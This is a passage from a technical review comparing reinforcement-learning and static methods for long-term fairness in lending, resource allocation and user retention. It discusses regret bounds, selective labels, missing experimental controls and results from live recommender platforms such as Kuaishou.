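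1. It uses all earlier episodes to estimate the total future reward and total future fairness of each pair of thresholds in each state. Reward is 1 minus loss, and fairness is 1 minus disparity.
2. It adds a bonus to the estimates for combinations it has rarely tried, which encourages exploration.
3. It picks thresholds at random, favouring those with a high sum of reward and fairness, where fairness is multiplied by a price.
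4. It raises the price for the next episode if estimated fairness is too low, and lowers it if there is fairness to spare.

Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret (the total reward lost compared with the best policy) grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes K. The same holds for the total amount by which disparity exceeds its limit. The bounds on the per-episode averages therefore halve when K quadruples.

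The full bound is proportional to H²·√(d³·K), where d is the number of features the learner uses to describe a state and an action. The experiments had up to 150 rounds (H) and 64 features (d). With those values, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound drops below the worst possible regret only after about 6 billion episodes, whereas L-UCBFair trained for 2,000 iterations. The guarantee shows that the method eventually learns, but it cannot explain the experimental results.

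It also requires a "linear MDP", in which the reward, the fairness and the probability of every next state are weighted sums of the same d features. Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to produce such features from 100,000 samples collected with random thresholds. The network learned to predict reward and fairness but not the next state, so they assumed that the next-state probabilities were also weighted sums of these features. A real lender could hardly run 100,000 rounds of random thresholds first.

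The other learner, R-TD3, has no guarantee. It uses TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method, with a weight on disparity that rises steadily from near 0 to 1 over the run. In a run of 150 rounds, disparity counts for 10% of the objective in round 15 and 90% in round 135. This schedule allows unequal treatment at first if the population ends up more equal.

### What the learners gained and what they paid

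The main test used the Adult data, with men and women as the groups and an income above $50,000 as the qualification. Yin and colleagues ran every method from the same 16 starting states for 150 rounds. The reward was the share of the population that the classifier correctly accepted, and disparity was the violation of statistical parity. The myopic policies drove the groups' qualification rates apart, and disparity grew over time under Myopic-Fair. Both reinforcement learners brought both groups to high qualification rates and had lower average losses.

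In a synthetic population, high acceptance rates brought more immediate reward but discouraged people from qualifying, so L-UCBFair accepted fewer people at first. Its reward per round was therefore up to about 0.1 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of a greedy classifier with no fairness rule.

The learners and the baselines share a loss and a disparity measure, so this comparison isolates the horizon better than the retention experiments do. The isolation isn't complete, because Myopic-Fair and Maxmin-Fair give disparity a fixed weight while both learners vary it. A bigger problem is the reward, under which accepting an unqualified person costs nothing. The best one-round policy is to accept everybody, which also satisfies statistical parity exactly. All four baselines therefore have the same ideal choice, and in this population it is a disastrous one for later rounds. (On the Adult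 data they seem to have fallen short even of that, since Myopic-Fair's disparity reached 0.07 in some states.)

Yin and colleagues also tried a reward that adds 0.8 times the share of people the classifier correctly refuses. On synthetic data, the myopic policies then left both groups at intermediate qualification rates instead of driving them to low ones, while R-TD3 generally brought them closer to full qualification. On the Adult data, R-TD3 had no clear benefit over the baselines, which Yin and colleagues describe as a negative result and a risk for real deployments. This reward fits a lender that loses money on defaults better than the reward in the main test does.

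With the same reward, R-TD3 had lower total disparity over 150 rounds than a version that ignored disparity, but its total loss was higher.

In another task, Yin and colleagues defined disparity as the gap between the groups' qualification rates. Today's classifier can't change today's qualification rates, so the myopic baselines can't use this measure to choose between classifiers. Both learners brought the groups to equal rates, and R-TD3 did so with a lower average loss than L-UCBFair, despite having no guarantee.

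But in all these populations, people qualify less often when acceptance is easy, so the learners succeed largely by discovering that a strict policy works better. In a population where acceptance strongly helped people qualify later, a lenient policy would work better, and these experiments don't show how well the learners would find it.

### PPO in three simulators

Several later studies use simulators that D'Amour and colleagues at Google built for *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes their lending simulation, which extended the one-step model of Liu and colleagues to 100 steps. A lender that followed equal opportunity made far more loans to the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising lender did, but the group's credit scores fell further behind. Whether the group was better off depends on whether access to loans matters more than credit scores.

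Equal opportunity in every round also failed to produce equal opportunity overall. Suppose a lender satisfies equal opportunity each year by accepting 50% of creditworthy applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. If group A has 100 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, the lender accepts 80% of them over the two years. If group B has 300 and then 100, the lender accepts 60% of them.

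Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, trained PPO on this problem and two others. They changed the advantage that PPO assigns to each action. With Δ for the current disparity, Δ′ for the next one and ω for the tolerated level, the new advantage is

β₀ × advantage + β₁ × min(0, ω − Δ) + β₂ × min(0, Δ − Δ′)

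where the last term applies only if Δ is above ω. Take weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, a tolerance of 0.05 and a current disparity of 0.20. An action with an ordinary advantage of 0.10 keeps an advantage of 0.025 if disparity falls, but drops to 0 if disparity rises to 0.25.

The middle term is the same for every action in a given state, so, like a baseline, it doesn't change the plain policy gradient on average. It can still matter in PPO, where clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. Only the last term distinguishes fairer actions from less fair ones, and it covers just the next round, whereas the method optimizes reward over many rounds.

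Yu and colleagues compared A-PPO with PPO that has a fairness penalty in its reward (R-PPO), PPO without any fairness term (G-PPO), and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method for learning under constraints. Each simulator also had hand-designed static policies.

In the attention allocation task, an inspector distributes six units of attention among several sites. Each unit lowers a site's incident rate by 0.1, and the rate rises by 0.1 at any site that gets no attention. Disparity is the largest difference between sites in the share of incidents found. With five sites, all the PPO versions earned more reward than a greedy policy that sends each unit wherever it is most likely to find an incident. The greedy policy was the fairest at the end of the run, but A-PPO and R-PPO were more consistent throughout.

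With ten sites, the greedy policy collapsed, and A-PPO clearly beat R-PPO. CPO was about as fair as A-PPO but took two to three times as long to train. The greedy policy still had less disparity than R-PPO and G-PPO, so this is another case where a policy had a small gap but performed terribly.

The simulator's rule explains the collapse. If all six units go to one of five sites, that site's rate falls by 0.6 and the other four rates rise by a total of 0.4, so incidents decline overall. With ten sites, the other nine rates rise by a total of 0.9, so incidents increase. Spreading the six units over at least five of the ten sites would reduce the total again, as long as no site's rate has reached zero. A simple static rule could therefore have avoided the collapse, but Yu and colleagues did not test one.

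In the lending experiment, the static policy was stronger. It maximised profit subject to equal opportunity and was given the true score distributions and repayment probabilities, which PPO lacked. It was the fairest policy of all, but A-PPO earned more and kept disparity competitive. CPO was among the fairest but did not make a profit.

The PPO versions with a fairness term also earned more than G-PPO, even though G-PPO was trained only to maximize profit. Adding a fairness term cannot raise the highest achievable profit, so G-PPO's training must have failed to find some more profitable policies. Yu and colleagues note that profit roughly tracked the number of loans, so the fairness terms may have helped by increasing lending.

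**Epidemic control.** The learner gives out one vaccine per step for 20 steps in a small social network. Disparity compares vaccinations per new infection in two communities. A-PPO and R-PPO tied for the best fairness, and R-PPO had slightly higher reward. Both beat two static policies, which vaccinated people at random or in order of their number of contacts. CPO was again among the fairest but had the lowest reward.

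Across the three simulators, PPO usually outperformed the static policies it was compared with. Only one of those static policies, the one for lending, included a fairness rule, and it was fairer than PPO. Building fairness into the advantage instead of the reward made a large difference only with ten sites.

### When refusals hide the outcome

These learners all see information that a real lender lacks, because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. This problem is known as selective labels. It resembles the problem with users who have left, except that the lender still sees the applications of people it refused.

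*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a lender can badly mismeasure fairness when it has data only on the people it accepted. Equal opportunity compares the share of creditworthy applicants accepted in each group. Among accepted applicants, that share is 100% in every group, so the measured disparity is always zero, whatever the true disparity is.

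Their method, SELLF, adds a second model that predicts the missing outcomes. For a gap in qualification rates, the measured and true values are related by

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the model's average error on those people. If the model overestimates repayment by 10 points in both groups, and the lender refuses 50% of one group and 20% of the other, the measured gap is off by 3 points. To guarantee a true gap of at most 5 points, Valdrighi and colleagues require both the measured gap and this error to be at most 2.5.

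The lender cannot observe ε directly, so SELLF estimates it from people whom earlier policies accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. This works poorly if the lender has rarely accepted anyone like them. SELLF therefore adds a penalty for separating accepted and refused people too sharply, which leads it to accept some risky applicants to learn about them. The rest of the method is PPO with Yu and colleagues' advantage regularisation.

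Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in three simulators based on US credit scores, COMPAS and a Brazilian school exam, with a target disparity of 0.05. POCAR is Yu and colleagues' PPO with advantage regularisation. Its "oracle" version has access to every outcome. ELBERT is another learner designed for long-term fairness, and FOCOPS is a general method for learning under constraints. Every learner starts with 1,000 units, so a reward below 1,000 is a loss.

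| Method | Lending: disparity | Reward | Bail: disparity | Reward | School: disparity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 999 | 0.15 | 1,220 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 839 | 0.14 | 1,203 |
| POCAR (oracle) | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 920 | 0.12 | 1,069 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 0.13 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 1,162 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 758 | 0.18 | 1,211 |
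| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 991 | 0.12 | 1,132 |

In the lending simulator, which used equal opportunity, advantage regularisation had almost no effect by itself because POCAR always measured a disparity of zero. SELLF cut disparity to 0.03 (the paper's text gives 0.05, the same as the oracle). However, it gained only 246 units, about 61% less than PPO's 625 but still more than the oracle gained.

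The bail simulator is a weaker test of planning because no learner finished above 1,000, which is what refusing bail to everyone would give. FOCOPS ended at exactly 1,000 in every run. SELLF lost 9 units, but it was the only method in the table to reach the disparity target when disparity was measured by how often decisions were correct in each group.

Only the school simulator measured disparity by who qualifies, and every method missed the target there. SELLF and the oracle reached a disparity of 0.12 and plain PPO reached 0.15, each with an uncertainty of about 0.01. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that the starting population and its dynamics largely determine who qualifies, so the learner has less influence. All the methods raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate over time, and SELLF raised it the most.

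These tests include only reinforcement learners, so they give no direct evidence on whether planning beats a static rule. A lender that knows how people respond may not need a learner. Valdrighi and colleagues cite *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) on settings where a fixed threshold can lead the population to a fair equilibrium. The lender then plans only once, when it chooses the threshold. In the example with four probabilities, a lender that knew them could calculate the long-run rates of 50% and 60% directly, as g₀/(1 − g₁ + g₀), and keep the same policy in every round.

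## How much do these comparisons show about real systems?

A reinforcement learner may beat a static method because of its longer horizon, but the two methods can also differ in their goal, in whether they can train repeatedly in a simulator, and in what information they have about how people respond. The table shows which of these four differences are present in three of the studies above.

| Comparison | Goal | Horizon | Practice in a simulator | Knowledge of how people respond |
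|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: PG, TRPO and PPO against static methods | Differs | Differs | Differs | Neither has it |
| Chen and colleagues: optimal control against static methods | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Yin and colleagues: learners against Myopic-Fair | Nearly the same | Differs | Differs | Neither has it |
| Eutopia: performative against ordinary policy gradient | The same | The same | Similar | Differs |

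In the retention study, Chen and colleagues scored all seven methods on participation, but set only four of them to maximise it. The other three, ERM, minimax and DRO, minimise prediction loss.

Yin and colleagues come closest to testing the horizon alone, because Myopic-Fair combines the same loss and disparity as the learners' objective. The exception is the task where disparity meant a gap in qualification rates, which the myopic baselines could not take into account. A rule that scored each classifier by the qualification rates one round later could have done so, as could Raab and Liu's feedback rule. The learners also had many episodes of practice, but a baseline that can calculate its one-round objective directly has little to gain from practice.

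Both of Eutopia's main learners plan ahead, so comparing them provides no evidence about static methods. The comparison should show how much a response model helps, but the two learners also differ in how they attribute results to individual loans. Running Eutopia with constant application rates could separate the two effects. According to *Simulating Eutopia*, this setting turns the simulator into an ordinary MDP. If the performative learner still won by a wide margin there, its knowledge of how application rates respond could not be the main reason.

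### The missing control

The example with classifiers A, B and C shows how much of the gain can come from changing the goal rather than from planning further ahead. A company that retrains for average accuracy (ERM) picks A every time, and after five rounds the smaller group's density is 0.205. A company that looks only one round ahead, but tries to maximise the lower density, picks C in the first round and reaches 0.568 by the fifth. The best five-round plan reaches 0.601. The change of goal therefore accounts for 0.363 of the total gain of 0.396 over ERM, or 92%, and the longer horizon accounts for the other 8%. Minimax training reaches 0.453, and the change of goal accounts for 78% of the gain over that. These shares are specific to an invented example, but anyone who compared only ERM with the five-round planner would attribute the whole gain to planning.

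The retention study lacks an intermediate method, a myopic learner with the participation goal. This could be PG, TRPO or PPO, trained in the same simulator but rewarded only for the densities that directly follow each release. Its reward for each round would have to depend on the densities in the next round. Setting the discount factor to 0 would not achieve this, because in Chen and colleagues' formulas the reward in round t depends on who is already present in round t, which that round's predictions cannot change.

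The "greedy" planner in the workshop version is such a control for optimal control, and it matched the full planner except on the synthetic data under the one-error rule. For reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent comes from a commercial video app. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a learner called RLUR to shorten the time until users of Kuaishou, a Chinese app, open it again. Before testing it live, they built a simulator from logs of real sessions and compared five methods:

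| Method | Average days until return | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, a trial-and-error search for ranking weights | 2.036 | 0.587 |
| TD3, a standard reinforcement learner | 2.009 | 0.592 |
| Basic RLUR, counting only the next return (γ = 0) | 2.001 | 0.596 |
| Basic RLUR, counting later returns too (γ = 0.9) | 1.961 | 0.601 |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 0.618 |

The two basic versions share a goal, an algorithm and a simulator, and differ only in how far ahead they plan. Planning further ahead added 0.005 to retention, about a sixth of full RLUR's lead over CEM. The largest gain, 0.017, came from techniques that make a noisy, delayed reward easier to learn from. This comparison is not quite the missing control, because even the version with γ = 0 plans across all the requests within one session. The paper gives no error bars for these figures.

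A fixed policy can also take the future into account. In *Fair Incentives for Repeated Engagement*, Freund and Hssaine (2021) study payments to people whose decision to keep participating depends on what they receive. They prove that, under two fairness rules that forbid treating groups differently on average, the best fixed payment scheme is asymptotically optimal for the dynamic problem. They also show that a changing scheme can discriminate unintentionally. If pay alternates between high and low, a group that is mostly present in the high-pay periods earns more on average, even though everyone present at any one time gets the same offer. Designing the fixed scheme still requires knowing how participation responds to pay.

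### Invented departures

In nearly all the retention simulations above, the researchers chose the rule that links errors to departures. The main exception is the autocomplete study by Hashimoto and colleagues, who took the rule from workers' answers. The choice of rule matters because TRPO's large lead on the synthetic data depended on whether users left after one error or three.

The real datasets do little to fix this. Nobody in Adult or COMPAS was a user of the classifier, and a defendant cannot opt out of a risk score. Chen and colleagues call both datasets static and apply the same invented departure rules to them as to the synthetic points, so only the features and labels are real.

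More credit data of this kind would not help researchers estimate how people respond to decisions. *Simulating Eutopia* points out that a credit dataset is a snapshot taken under one fixed acceptance rule. Researchers would need to see the same people over repeated decisions and know what they would have done under a different rule, and the dataset shows neither. Cai and colleagues' simulator has a better foundation because its predictions of when users leave and return are based on logs of repeated sessions.

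Chen and colleagues write that properly testing a control method requires real users, which they call "often costly and unattainable", and they leave such tests to future work. Yin and colleagues say that truly validating their approach would require deploying it on actual populations, which "may be practically and ethically fraught".

### What it costs to learn from real people

Yin and colleagues study a learner that has no simulator and improves only through live decisions. Their regret and disparity bounds therefore limit the total harm done while it learns. In their experiments, loss and disparity fell gradually over 2,000 training iterations. Yin and colleagues concede that affected people may find it hard to accept lower utility or unfair treatment during training, especially when the guarantees rest on assumptions that may not hold.

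Even a simple trial can involve much of a small group. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new recogniser would cut monthly departures among speakers of one accent from 20% to 15%. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 900 speakers for each recogniser. If 10,000 people with that accent use the service, the trial involves 18% of them. If only 2,000 do, it involves 90%. The half with the worse recogniser would lose about 45 more people than the other half. This trial compares only two recognisers over one month, and a policy-gradient learner tries far more variations.

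A company can avoid some of this harm by measuring error rates on recordings, which doesn't expose anyone to a bad recogniser. It needs live users only to measure how people react to errors.

The objection is stronger in lending, because a bank would have to use rules that it expects to fail in order to measure long-term harm to a protected group. *Simulating Eutopia* calls this "neither ethically defensible nor compatible with fair-lending regulations" and gives it as the reason for using a simulator.

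Recommendation platforms do explore on real people, probably because a bad choice does each person little harm. RLUR draws its ranking weights at random around a preferred value for every request, so the worst outcome is usually a few dull videos. Cai and colleagues still left TD3 out of the live test because its training was unstable.

### Do people leave services that fail them?

The evidence above on speech recognition is self-reported, from a survey and an interview. Chen and colleagues describe speakers with unfamiliar accents gradually giving up voice software, but only as a scenario to motivate their model. A direct test would record how often a system misunderstands each speaker and check months later who still uses it.

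Data from Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform in Japan, come closer to a direct test. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) found that users with few recent employer matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches made little difference to users who already had several. But people who are losing interest may also attract fewer matches, so this pattern alone does not show that poor service drives people away.

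They then ran an experiment with about 6,000 recruiters, who see a ranked list of candidates on the platform and can message those they like. For about half of the recruiters, the platform moved candidates up the list if they had received fewer than three recent messages and were still a plausible match. Over four weeks, the odds of leaving were 4.3% lower among users shown to these recruiters (p = 0.128). The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10% lower to 1% higher, so the result is encouraging but inconclusive. Many users were also shown to recruiters in both halves of the experiment, which would tend to make a real effect harder to detect.

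This experiment also tests a simple rule that aims for retention without planning, similar to the control missing from the retention study. The rule adds a bonus to some scores without changing the underlying model.

The Norwegian electricity trial iFlex provides evidence about participation over time, but not about errors. Statnett, which operates Norway's transmission grid, gave households artificial hourly prices on selected winter days and measured how much power they used. *A rich dataset of hourly residential electricity consumption data and survey answers* (Hofmann and Siebenbrunner, 2023) describes volunteer households split into treatment and control groups, with 742 in a pilot and 3,741 in the full trial.

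Chen and Xu (2026), in *Fairness as an Investment*, reanalysed these data (a different Chen from the author of the retention study). Households that had responded more to recent price events cut their consumption more in later ones, and the increase levelled off as past response grew. Chen and Xu take this to mean that taking part keeps people engaged. But a household with an electric car can easily cut its consumption every time, so past response would predict later response even without affecting it. Statnett randomised the prices, not how much each household had responded before. A trial could test for engagement by giving some households more events early on and comparing everyone's response later.

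Chen and Xu also simulated a company that pays 257 of these households to reduce demand. If it always calls on the cheapest households first, the others lose the habit of taking part. A rule that limits inequality in each round increased long-run profit at moderate strength and reduced it when too strict. The company did not have to plan ahead, because following the rule in the current round also brought the future benefit. But that benefit depends on whether households really do lose the habit when they are not called on. When Chen and Xu weakened this effect, the gain shrank, and strict versions of the rule became unprofitable.

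### Has reinforcement learning kept more users on real platforms?

On Kuaishou, the reinforcement learning method RLUR outperformed CEM by a small margin. Cai and colleagues randomly split users between the two methods and followed them for more than 100 days. By then, RLUR's users opened the app 0.45% more often than CEM's, and RLUR had 0.2% more daily active users. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. The company has since launched RLUR across the app. Much of the improvement appeared suddenly between days 80 and 100, which the paper does not explain.

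*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a second learner on the same platform raised weekly retention by 0.021% in a late 2024 test on 20% of users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports much larger gains in a conversational product with about 6,700 users per arm. A policy trained with the help of a value model increased the share of users who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned within a week by 2.60 points.

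De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommendation as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. A few successes at large companies are compatible with that description.

Live tests like these have the same problem as the simulations, because the new system can differ from the old one in its goal as well as in how far ahead it plans. A changed goal alone can produce a gain of similar size. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, trained a model to predict which saved images people would come back to, apparently without planning over several rounds. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports 0.10% more active users in a two-month test with about 12 million users per arm.

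RLUR also has a narrower planning objective than the methods in the retention study. Its state describes one user, and its reward is that user's next visits. It does not account for how a user's departure changes the data for the next model or the service that other members of the group receive. Its success shows that reinforcement learning can bring individual users back more often, which is only one part of the feedback loop.

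Results by group are scarcer. RLUR's inputs include each user's age, gender and location, but Cai and colleagues report only totals. They trained separate policies for very active and less active users because the very active ones would otherwise have dominated the learning, much as a majority group can in ERM, but they do not report separate results for the two groups. Ute and colleagues break their results down by how many messages and views users had received before. Another Pinterest study, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), gives results by user state, which reflects how active people are. Neither breakdown would show whether speakers of one dialect were leaving.

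Studies of real systems can report effects separately by group. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026), a field study of video recommendation, did so for age, gender and size of city. The effect fell steadily with age and did not differ significantly between men and women.

For gains as small as Kuaishou's, a breakdown by group would be mostly noise. If 80% of users normally return, a single comparison needs about 10 million users per arm to detect a change of 0.05 percentage points. To detect that change in a group that makes up 5% of users, the test would need 200 million users per arm. Serious harm would be much easier to detect, since about 25,000 members of a group in each arm are enough to reveal a drop of one percentage point.
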